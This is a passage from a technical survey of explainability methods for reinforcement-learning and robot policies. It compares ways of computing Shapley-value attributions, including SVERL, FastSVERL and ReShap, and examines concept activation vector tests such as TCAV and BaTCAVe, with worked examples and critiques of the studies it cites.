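$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{F}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. For the car, $v$ is 0 with neither sensor and 1 with either or both. Whichever sensor comes first raises the brake command from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orderings, so each scores 0.5.

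Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to $v(\mathcal{F}) - v(\emptyset)$, the same property that integrated gradients have under the name completeness.
- **Linearity:** if the target is a weighted sum of two other targets, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
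- **Nullity:** a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets 0.

Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all features would satisfy those three axioms but still give credit to features that do nothing.

They illustrate the formula with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a vote and no party can do so alone, so each gets a score of 1/3. The voting rules determine $v(C)$ for every coalition, but a policy maps only complete states to actions, so it defines only $v(\mathcal{F})$. For a robot with eight inputs, 255 of the 256 values are left undefined. The axioms give unique scores once those values are chosen, but they provide no way to choose them.

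### Filling in the unknown values

One way to handle a missing feature is to replace its value with a fixed placeholder, such as −1 for "unknown". But unless the placeholder appeared in training, the network will process it as an ordinary reading. Another option is to train a new policy for every subset of features. Beechey and colleagues reject this as a way to explain an existing policy, because each new policy solves a different problem and may have little in common with the original.

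Most researchers leave the policy alone and average its output over possible values of the unknown features. They do this in two ways:

$$v_{\text{ind}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_C = x_C\big].$$

Here $\bar C$ is the set of unknown features, and capital letters stand for values drawn from recorded states. Independent replacement, on the left, keeps the known values and takes the unknown ones from a randomly chosen state, whether or not they are compatible with the known values. Conditional averaging, on the right, uses only states in which the known features have their current values. These methods are also called marginal and conditional, or off-manifold and on-manifold. The popular package SHAP uses independent replacement.

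Suppose a gripper has a touch sensor on each finger. Both sensors read 1 when the gripper holds something and 0 otherwise, so they always agree. The two values are equally likely. The policy lifts the arm if the left sensor reads 1 and ignores the right sensor. The target is the probability of lifting in state (1, 1).

| | Independent replacement | Conditional averaging |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with no sensor known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
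| $v$ with only the left sensor known | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with only the right sensor known | 0.5 | 1 |
| $v$ with both sensors known | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of the left sensor** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score of the right sensor** | **0** | **0.25** |

The methods give different results only when the right sensor alone is known. Independent replacement then samples the left reading at random, so half of its samples are the state (0, 1), which never occurs. Conditional averaging averages only over real states with a right reading of 1. The left reading is also 1 in all of them, so the policy always lifts.

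With independent replacement, the left sensor adds 0.5 in both orderings. With conditional averaging, whichever sensor comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Both pairs of scores satisfy all four axioms. Conditional averaging satisfies nullity even though the policy never reads the right sensor, because nullity applies only to features that never change $v$, and the right sensor changes $v$ when it comes first.

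### The case for each answer

The argument for independent replacement is that a feature the policy does not use should score zero. If the right sensor broke, the robot would behave the same, so a technician who relied on the sensor's score of 0.25 might replace it needlessly.

The argument against simple replacement is that it feeds the policy impossible states, unlike anything in its training data. On a robot arm, it can combine the joint angles of one pose with the hand position of another. In *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) use Shapley scores to steer training and warn that simple replacement can break kinematics and other physical constraints. Conditional averaging satisfies these constraints but needs conditional distributions, which are hard to model when there are many features.

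Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional averaging. They prove that, of all policies that use only the features in $C$, the conditional average has the lowest mean squared error relative to the original policy's action probabilities, over the states the original policy visits. They also argue that the zero guarantee has little practical value, because neural networks tend to use every input at least slightly.

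I find that last argument hard to accept as it stands. Suppose the policy lifts with probability $0.99\,x_L + 0.01\,x_R$, where $x_L$ and $x_R$ are the two readings.

Independent replacement gives the right sensor a score of 0.005, about what one would expect for an input that hardly matters. Conditional averaging still gives it 0.25.

Conditional averaging also cannot distinguish policies that act alike in every state that normally occurs. One policy might read only the left sensor, another only the right, and a third might lift only if both read 1. Conditional averaging gives each sensor a score of 0.25 under all three policies. Independent replacement gives the left and right sensors 0.5 and 0 for the first policy, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third. These differences come entirely from states that do not normally occur, but a sensor failure would produce such states.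 Independent replacement therefore seems better for questions about hardware faults. Conditional averaging suits questions about information, such as whether an observer who saw only the right sensor could predict the action.

Conditional averaging is also difficult with continuous features. A joint angle of 41.237 degrees may appear only once in the recordings. An average over exact matches would include only the current state, so any single feature would seem to determine the action completely, and all features would get the same score. Conditional averaging on a real robot therefore needs a model of which feature values tend to occur together, and that model's errors affect the scores.

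### Causal Shapley values and the robotic lever

Causal Shapley values replace conditioning with intervention:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_C = x_C)\big].$$

The $do$ means that we force the known features to their current values, which affects the features that depend on them but not the features that influence them.

In the gripper example, a held object triggers both sensors. Forcing the right sensor to 1 has no effect on the left one, so the left scores 0.5 and the right scores 0. If the left input were instead a copy of the right sensor's signal, forcing the right sensor to 1 would also set the left input to 1, and each would score 0.25, although the policy still reads only the left input. The causal scores depend on how the robot works, and a person has to supply that knowledge. When no input influences another, the causal scores equal those from independent replacement.

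In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation Controlled using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared causal and marginal Shapley values on a small robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. They trained the policy in two simulators, then ran it on the real arm for 15 episodes. The policy receives eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs movements for three joints and a command to open or close the gripper.

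For the causal version, they ordered the inputs by influence: the target angle, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle. This order was partly a compromise, because the software required a place for the target angle, which influences no other input, and could not express that the joint angles do not influence the gripper opening.

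Remman and colleagues then explained three moments: pushing the lever, grasping it and pulling it. Independent replacement generally gave more credit to the two distances, which made up more than half of the total score for three of the four commands during the pull. The causal version generally shifted credit to the joint angles, because moving the joints changes the distances. An earlier study of the same task had found that the joint angles contributed surprisingly little, which may be partly because it assumed independent features.

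Remman and colleagues conclude that causal scores can agree better with human intuition. They argue that the policy moves the joints, which is difficult to control without knowing where they are. But during the grasp, the causal version gave the lever's current angle the lowest score overall. They found this curious, since the lever's position should matter for grasping it, and they suspect that its credit went to inputs earlier in the order.

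Intuition about the arm can't show what the network computes. If the policy mostly uses the distances, independent replacement describes the network correctly, and the causal scores describe the network and the arm together. The study shows that the choice between the two methods changes the ranking of inputs on a real robot, but three moments judged by intuition are weak evidence that one ranking is better.

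### SVERL: behaviour, outcome and prediction

The missing values also depend on the target. Beechey and colleagues' SVERL framework (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) defines a separate characteristic function $v(C)$ for each of three targets.

For behaviour, it is the average probability of the action $a$ over states the policy visits that match the known features:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a)\mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

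For prediction, an estimate $\hat v$ of the return takes the place of the action probability:

$$\hat v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat v(S)\mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

The outcome function is different because missing information can change what the agent does:

$$\tilde v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[G_t\mid S_t = s\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is a modified policy that uses only the known features in state $s$, where it acts with probabilities $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$, and follows the original policy in all other states. The outcome score therefore measures how much the information in this one state contributes to the return.

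Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show why this matters with a small gridworld. An agent starts in one of two cells in the bottom row and must go north twice to reach a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10. The best action is north in every cell, so neither coordinate affects the action.

They then apply Shapley values to the optimal action-value function $Q^*(s, \text{north})$, which is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the row above. The average is 8.5 when neither coordinate is known. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers it to 8, whether or not the horizontal position is known. The vertical coordinate therefore gets a score of −0.5 and the horizontal coordinate gets 0. The behaviour and outcome scores are zero for both coordinates, since the agent goes north and collects 8 whichever coordinates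 it knows.

The −0.5 correctly explains the prediction, because being further from the goal does mean a lower return, but it is not a reason for going north. A feature can also matter to the outcome when its prediction score is zero. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so the predicted return is always zero and every prediction score is zero. But the outcome scores highlight the opponent's two marks that the agent has to block.

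A driving example in the 2025 paper gives different scores for all three targets. A car follows road signs that show an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, both turns lead to the goal by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Each action costs 1 and the goal pays 10. The arrow and the distance get equal scores in every case:

| Target | First sign: right, 10 miles | Second sign: left, 2 miles |
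|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the chosen turn) | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Outcome (return collected) | 0 each | 2.5 each |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 each | 0.25 each |

The first sign determines the turn but has no effect on the return. The second sign affects both. Beechey and colleagues say that the car follows the arrows and does not use the distances, but the distance still gets half the credit because each distance appears with only one arrow. The gripper example has the same problem, which here passes from the behaviour function to the outcome scores. A reader of the table could easily conclude that covering up the distances would reduce the car's return, when it would have no effect.

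The scores are also easy to over-interpret, because people can find a plausible explanation for them even when they are mislabeled. In a taxi game, the 2023 paper explained at some length why the taxi's horizontal position contributed less than its vertical position. The 2025 paper reports that the two scores had been swapped by accident. It adds that the explanation was partly right, but considered only some of the feature combinations that make up a Shapley value.

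Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour scores average to zero over all the states the policy visits, however important the feature is, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. The same holds for prediction scores. Feature rankings across many states therefore often use absolute values, which lose the direction of each effect.

### Did earlier work confuse the targets?

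In 2023, Beechey and colleagues called earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning "incorrect or incomplete." In their 2025 paper, they list eleven such studies and complain of unclear targets.

The paper's review of these studies supports a weaker claim. It sorts them by target without apparent difficulty. Three scored a value function, seven scored the chosen action and one scored action probabilities. The review warns against reading value-function scores as explanations of behaviour, but it gives no example of a study that did so.

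The lever study is one of the seven. Remman and colleagues state clearly that they are explaining the policy's four commands, and they make no claim about the return. Their study is incomplete in that it leaves outcomes unexplained, but they do not confuse the two targets. The 2023 paper also groups the study with work that implicitly assumes independent features, although the study's purpose was to question that assumption.

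Some studies with discrete actions averaged the numbers that label the actions, and the technical criticism of this seems right. If 1 means left, 2 means stay and 3 means right, the average of left and right is "stay", which is meaningless. Averaging action probabilities instead avoids this problem.

A later paper, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), is a clearer case of confusion. It describes SVERL as a way of explaining the outputs of value functions, the practice that Beechey and colleagues had criticised as insufficient.

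### Lowering the cost

Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ features involves all $2^n$ subsets of them, and each subset requires an average over states. A state with 36 features has about 69 billion subsets. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) introduce FastSVERL, which replaces both the sum over subsets and the average over states with trained networks.

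One network learns the characteristic function. It receives a state in which an impossible value marks the unknown features, and it is trained to predict the policy's action probability for the complete state. Many complete states look the same once features are hidden, so the network can't predict the probability for each one exactly. Predicting the average probability over those states minimizes the squared error, and this is the conditional average that SVERL needs.

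Another network learns the scores. For randomly chosen subsets $C$, training minimises

$$\Big(v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i\Big)^2,$$

so that the scores of the known features add up to the change they cause. Subsets appear in training with frequencies that make the Shapley values the best solution. A final correction spreads any remaining error equally over the features to restore efficiency. After training, one pass through the network gives the scores for any state. Outcome scores need a further network that estimates returns under the modified policy.

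Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on reinforcement learning agents, mainly in versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a version with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute exact values, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would matter for a score of 0.25. The scores are also less accurate when they rely on an approximate characteristic function, because errors accumulate.

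The computation required grew with the number of states but barely with the number of features. In Mastermind versions with 24 to 36 features and up to hundreds of billions of states, the behaviour networks each converged after roughly 0.7 to 1.3 million training updates. Nobody can compute the exact values at that size, so convergence shows only that training stabilised. The score network may have learned to fit the characteristic network's errors.

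In the small version of the game, replacing the characteristic network with the policy's output in a single randomly chosen state that matches the known features halved the training time. Each sample is noisy, but the noise averages out during training, and the final accuracy matched that of training with exact characteristic values.

For robotics, the main limits are that the experiments cover only discrete actions and that continuous states require a good model of which states the policy visits. Beechey and Şimşek regard building such a model as an open challenge. They also did not test whether the explanations help users.

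### ReShap: copying a policy into a readable model

Qian and colleagues combine Shapley scores with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy. They trained agents with three reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) on the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner and on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. They recorded 1,000 episodes per environment and fitted decision trees and logistic and linear regressions to predict the agent's action from the state.

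The Shapley scores are a separate analysis of the same agents and are not used to build the surrogates, so a surrogate's success is not evidence that the scores are right.

The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's return. It omits A2C on the Atari games, where the agent repeated a single action throughout and any surrogate could copy it perfectly.

| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
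|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities. It might predict 6.76, which is rounded to action 7, even if actions 6 and 7 are unrelated.

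The last row shows why return is a poor measure of an explanation. The tree chose the same action as the LunarLander DQN agent in 78.0% of states but earned less than half the agent's return. Logistic regression agreed with the agent in 73.0% of states and earned almost twice its return. Qian and colleagues treat return as the primary measure and agreement, which they call fidelity, as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants a replacement controller, but not for someone who wants to know why the agent lands badly, because a surrogate that lands much better represents a different policy.

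Qian and colleagues cut the published trees to three levels to make them readable, but they measured agreement and return with the full trees. Their results therefore do not measure how well the shortened trees match the agents.

In LunarLander, the inputs are physical quantities, and the results make sense. Vertical speed has the highest Shapley scores for all three agents. The PPO tree first tests whether the lander is descending faster than a threshold, and in one example it then fires the main engine. In the Atari games, a network first compresses the screen into 16 unnamed learned features. The MsPacman tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but nobody knows whether that feature concerns a ghost, a pellet or a wall. Qian and colleagues had a language model put the tree's decisions into words, but the text mostly repeats the thresholds.

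They also showed 50 participants MsPacman states and the PPO agent's decision tree, and asked four questions about which action the tree would choose. They recorded participants' accuracy, response time, and trust in the tree on a five-point scale. This tests whether people can follow a tree, which they can do without knowing what feature 13 means. The questions also do not appear to match the published tree, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but none for feature 13, which the tree tests first. The study is therefore weak support for the conclusion that the method preserves human comprehension and trust.

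Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the image features lack meaning, and they plan to use vision-language models to obtain features that people can interpret.

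## Concepts that people define

A heatmap shows where the important inputs are, but not which of their properties mattered. Suppose a robot turns away from an orange box, and the heatmap highlights the box. The robot may have reacted to the box's orange colour, its darkness, or its distance. All three explanations fit the heatmap, but only the third implies that the robot would also turn away from a white box at the same distance.

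A person can name a property and test whether the network responds to it. The best-known method for this is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017).

### From examples to a direction

The method defines a concept by examples. For the bowl-grasping arm, fitting a concept activation vector takes five steps:

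1. Collect images in which the gripper is near the bowl. Kim and colleagues sometimes managed with 30 images per concept.
2. Collect a second set of random images.
3. Run both sets through the policy and record the activations of one layer.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
5. Take the vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length 1.

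Training the classifier does not change the policy. According to *FastCAV* (2025), low accuracy on new examples means that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept at the layer being tested. In the image classifiers that Kim and colleagues studied, colours were easy to separate in every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers.

High accuracy shows only that the layer contains the information, not that the policy acts on it.

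### Counting positive derivatives

To test whether the policy uses the concept, TCAV asks how the target would change if the layer's activations moved slightly in the direction $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v.$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activation for input $x$, and $h$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the target. The TCAV score is the share of inputs for which this derivative is positive:

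$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}.$$

For a classifier, $X$ contains all inputs of one class, such as zebras. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the concept vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $X$ contains four images.

| Image | Gradient of the target | Derivative along the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
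| 4 | (0, 2) | 1.6 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75. A score near 1 means the concept almost always raises the target, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

The score ignores the size of the derivatives. If the third gradient were ten times as large, its derivative would be −5 and the average derivative would fall from 0.475 to −0.65. The concept would then lower the target on average, but the score would still be 0.75.

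Saturation is a problem here, as it is for plain gradients. A derivative of zero does not count as positive, so a concept that drove a motor command to its limit in every image would score 0, the same as a concept that always lowers the command.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a case where they could check the right answer. They trained four classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the image that was sometimes wrong. They then tested the classifiers on pictures without captions to measure how much each relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. They also showed heatmaps to 50 people, who correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, barely above chance. These people never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that they would have understood those better.

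### Random directions can score highly too

The fitting procedure returns a vector for any two sets of images, even random ones, and that vector can get an extreme score. For example, if a policy's motor commands are weighted sums of the activations in its last hidden layer, the gradient of a command with respect to that layer is the same for every input. The derivative along any fixed vector then has the same sign for every input, so every vector, including a meaningless one, scores exactly 0 or 1.

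Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, each time with new random images. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes the test as a comparison with the scores of random concepts. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test correctly eliminated it.

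The test has two weaknesses that matter for robots. First, it changes the random images but keeps the same concept examples. If all the "near the bowl" frames were recorded in one afternoon, the vector may represent that afternoon's lighting and still pass. Second, with 500 runs, even tiny effects are statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 passes easily.

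### From classes to motor commands

Continuous motor commands have derivatives like any other output, but they do not come with classes, so it is unclear which inputs the score should cover. Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, replace the class with an action concept, a condition on the policy's output. An example is

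$$\Big(\frac{dx}{dt} > 0\Big) \wedge \Big(\frac{dz}{dt} < 0\Big) \wedge (d > 0.5),$$

which means that the hand moves right and down with the gripper open. The score then covers only the moments that meet the condition. Properties such as darkness are input concepts, which examples define as before. The derivative needs a single target, while this condition involves several commands, and the definition leaves open how to combine them. The reported arm results avoid the problem by taking one command at a time.

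Their method, BaTCAVe (Bayesian Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), also estimates how certain a score is. Many different boundaries may separate the concept examples from the others, so the method fits a probability distribution over vectors:

$$p(v \mid \text{examples}) \propto p(\text{labels} \mid v)\; p(v).$$

The prior $p(v)$ is a normal distribution. The result has no simple formula, so the method approximates it with a simpler distribution, draws $R$ vectors $v_r$ from that, and averages over them:

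$$\bar s = \frac{1}{R\,|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbb{1}\big[\nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v_r > 0\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the derivative is positive and 0 otherwise. Sagar and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Off-base:** the classifier has low accuracy on held-out examples. The explanation should not be trusted.
- **Imprecise:** accuracy is high, but so is the score's standard deviation. The two sets of examples may be too similar or, more likely, the test inputs may lack variety. The method cannot tell which.
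- **Precise:** accuracy is high and the standard deviation is low. Sagar and colleagues call these explanations highly trustworthy.

They leave the thresholds to the user, who might be lenient when debugging an assembly-line arm and strict when approving a self-driving car. I think "highly trustworthy" is too strong for the third case, because the vector could represent something other than its label even when a low standard deviation shows that the examples determine the score well.

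### The robot that learned darkness

Sagar and colleagues ran four experiments, and only the last, on simulated driving, used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The first used a JetBot, a small wheeled robot that uses an image classifier trained by supervised learning to detect whether its path is blocked. They fine-tuned a pretrained AlexNet network on 175 images labelled "obstacle", all showing an orange box, and 175 labelled "free". The classifier reached 100% validation accuracy.

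Sagar and colleagues then described the network to 20 engineering students with at least a year's experience training neural networks, showed them the training images, and asked what it had learned. Many students expected the network to separate orange from everything else. BaTCAVe instead gave darkness a high score, and the network's confidence changed when the researchers gradually altered the brightness of the box. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, orange became more important relative to darkness, which was closer to what they had wanted. In networks trained on a variety of obstacles, the method found no clear distinction between dark and light.

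The brightness check is good evidence that darkness mattered, but the evidence that it mattered more than orange is weaker. The darkness vector came from comparing dark images with light ones, while the orange vector came from comparing orange images with random coloured pixels. Changing the box's hue at constant brightness would have been a useful second check. The survey shows that experienced people can guess wrong from training data, but it did not test whether BaTCAVe's scores help them.

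### Arm policies and deviations near 0.49

The second experiment used policies that controlled a simulated arm. They were trained by behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning, to lift a cube, place a can and fit a nut, and they received sensor readings instead of images. The table shows some of the scores, with standard deviations. Z is the vertical axis.

| Task and command | Object readings | Hand position | Hand orientation | Gripper opening |
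|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift cube, Z | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.49 | 0.39 ± 0.48 |
| Pick and place, X | 1 ± 0 | 0.54 ± 0.49 | 0.96 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
| Pick and place, Y | 0 ± 0 | 0.70 ± 0.41 | 0.24 ± 0.43 | 0 ± 0 |
| Nut assembly, X | 0.64 ± 0.47 | 0.59 ± 0.49 | 0.44 ± 0.49 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |

Sagar and colleagues highlight the high scores and low uncertainty for the object, and the cube-lifting results fit that description. But many of the other standard deviations are about as large as they can be. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean $p$ has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.494 for a mean of 0.42. The standard deviation can only be that close to its maximum if nearly all the individual results are 0 or 1. A score of 0.42 ± 0.49 therefore means that the concept raises the command in about 42% of the results and does not in the other 58%. This is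 an inconclusive result, not evidence of a moderate effect.

In the full results for the three tasks, more than half of the 81 scores have a deviation of 0.48 or 0.49, including most of the scores for commands that rotate the hand. One entry, 0.28 ± 0.73, is mathematically impossible and presumably a misprint. The large deviations are probably due partly to the choice of layer. Sagar and colleagues tested the final linear layer, where each sampled vector should score 0 or 1 for all inputs at once.

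They also state that a higher score means a better explanation, but this does not hold for signed commands. The object's score of 0 ± 0 for movement along Y is as consistent as its 1 ± 0 along X. If the derivatives are negative rather than zero, the object readings reliably push the hand the other way.

It is also debatable whether these are concepts. To represent "object", Sagar and colleagues kept the object's readings from a real input and filled in the rest with random numbers. The comparison examples were entirely random. The vector therefore separates realistic object readings from noise and does not represent a property such as "the object is close".

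The third experiment trained a cube-lifting policy by behavioural cloning on 300 demonstrations, with a camera image and a written instruction as inputs. The concepts were parts of the image, such as the cube or the table, and three kinds of text: ten normal instructions, ten strings of gibberish and ten single verbs. The scores for the image concepts were very uncertain. Among the language concepts, verbs mattered most while the arm was lifting, and Sagar and colleagues conclude that the verb matters more than the rest of the sentence. However, the ten instructions differ only in the verb, as in "lift the box" and "grab the box", so the experiment gives little evidence about which words matter when a robot has to choose between a box and a bowl.

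### A driving policy and its layers

In the fourth experiment, Sagar and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy to steer and accelerate a simulated car from camera images. They tested colour concepts at moments when the steering command exceeded 2. The score for black, which represented the road, rose around time step 41, as the car steered back after pointing off the road. They interpreted this as the policy recovering by focusing on the road.

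The relative scores are less clear. Green scored 2.41 times as high as orange, the colour of the traffic cones, but black scored only 1.03 to 1.05 times as high as green. Random images scored 1.93 times as high as cones. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that small objects such as distant cones cover too few pixels to give a strong signal. A low score for cones therefore does not show that the policy ignores them.

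They also compared the network's last convolutional layer, which processes the image and scored 0, with its last fully connected layer, which scored 0.822. They concluded that the errors did not originate in the convolutional part, and that the policy needed more training rather than a better image encoder. I don't think this follows. A score of 0 means that no derivative was positive, so there could have been a consistent negative effect or no effect. The scores also don't measure whether a layer's information is correct.

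Scores can also change between layers of a network that works well. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes. For one class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although linear classifiers could detect shapes in every layer with more than 93% accuracy. Because the network between two layers is not linear, a step along one layer's concept vector generally has a different effect from a step along the other's.

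Complete contradictions between layers were rare. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (all agree), and the average was 0.84 for the synthetic pictures and 0.87 for photographs. But 23% of the scores for synthetic pictures and 14% of those for photographs were 0.5 or lower. The researchers recommend testing several layers so that a conclusion does not depend on one.

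A concept vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. When Nicolson and colleagues fitted a vector using stripes on the left, it mainly represented stripes on the left. For a driving policy, an obstacle on the left and one on the right should have opposite effects on steering, so a single "obstacle" vector could score near 0.5 even if the policy avoids both perfectly. Testing "obstacle on the left" and "obstacle on the right" separately would be better.

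### Directions that mix concepts

Concepts that occur together in the data often share a direction. Nicolson and colleagues examined the class "striped triangles" in two versions of their dataset. When colour and shape were independent, only stripes and triangles scored highly across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, red also scored highly. The classifier probably wasn't using red, since it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set.

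Robot demonstrations contain many such pairs. When the gripper is near the bowl, the arm is usually low and the gripper is about to close. A vector for "near the bowl" may represent all three, and BaTCAVe could still classify the explanation as precise. One check is to compare the angles between concept vectors. Another is to use what Kim and colleagues call a relative vector, which replaces the random images with examples of the competing concept. For "near the bowl", these could be frames in which the arm is low but far from the bowl.

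Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept activation vectors* that these vectors can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary examples in the comparison set. In a skin-cancer classifier, Nicolson and colleagues could separate medical concepts from random images with only 50–65% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept.

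Even with well-chosen examples, the classifier's weights can point in the wrong direction. Suppose two neurons have the activations

$$a_1 = c + b, \qquad a_2 = b,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the gripper is near the bowl and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the brightness of the scene, which varies a lot. Subtracting $a_2$ from $a_1$ gives exactly $c$, so a classifier will tend to find the direction $(1, -1)$. But being near the bowl only changes $a_1$. If a motor command depends only on $a_2$, its gradient is $(0, 1)$ and the derivative along the classifier's vector is negative. The concept appears to lower a command that it does not affect.

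Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, address this with pattern-based vectors. For a concept that is either present or absent, the vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, this gives $(1, 0)$ if both sets are equally bright on average, and the derivative is correctly zero. They tested the method on synthetic birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the wings, so an accurate classifier had to use that part. Pattern-based vectors detected this dependence perfectly in all three networks they tried, while the usual vectors did so in only one.

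Pahde and colleagues note that classifier-based vectors may still be better for detecting whether a concept is present. Averages also do not separate concepts that always occur together. If the arm is low in every "near the bowl" frame and high in all the others, the difference between the averages includes the arm's height.

A single direction may also not be enough to represent a concept. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) studied robot policies of types usually trained by imitation and found that activity related to success or failure occupied several directions.

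### Noisy votes

The vectors also change with the random examples used to fit them. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, text and tabular data were consistent with this result.

However, the TCAV score often did not become more stable. When an input's true derivative is almost zero, even a tiny error in the vector can flip the derivative's sign and change whether that input counts toward the score. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend fitting several vectors, each with a moderate number of random examples, and averaging their scores. The variance of this average is proportional to $1/s$ for $s$ independent runs.

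Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, prefer to use all the examples for one vector and replace the yes-or-no votes with gradual ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs, $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of the derivative due to the choice of examples, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the estimated probability that the true derivative is positive. If the errors are normally distributed, a smaller $\kappa$, equal to $1/\sqrt{s-1}$, reproduces the expected result of averaging $s$ runs with no more variance.

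In the example with four images, suppose every $\tau_i$ is 0.4 and $\kappa = 1$. The votes are 0.93, 0.69, 0.11 and 1.00, so the smooth score is 0.68, compared with an ordinary score of 0.75. If new random images change the second derivative from 0.2 to −0.1, the ordinary score drops to 0.50, but the smooth score drops only to 0.61.

Schnoor and colleagues tested this on bird photographs with ten attributes and ten classes, refitting the vectors 250 times in each setting. The version with the smaller $\kappa$ had the lowest variance of the methods they compared. But smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, and it does not correct a vector that mixes several concepts. The score still doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects the output. For example, with $\tau_i = 0.4$, derivatives of 1.6 and 160 both count as a full vote.

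None of these repairs helps if nobody thinks of the right concept. An engineer who shared the students' expectations about the JetBot might have tested the concepts "orange" and "distance" but not "darkness". Sagar and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the user's choice of concepts and plan to develop methods that discover concepts automatically.

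## Concepts found inside the network or built into it

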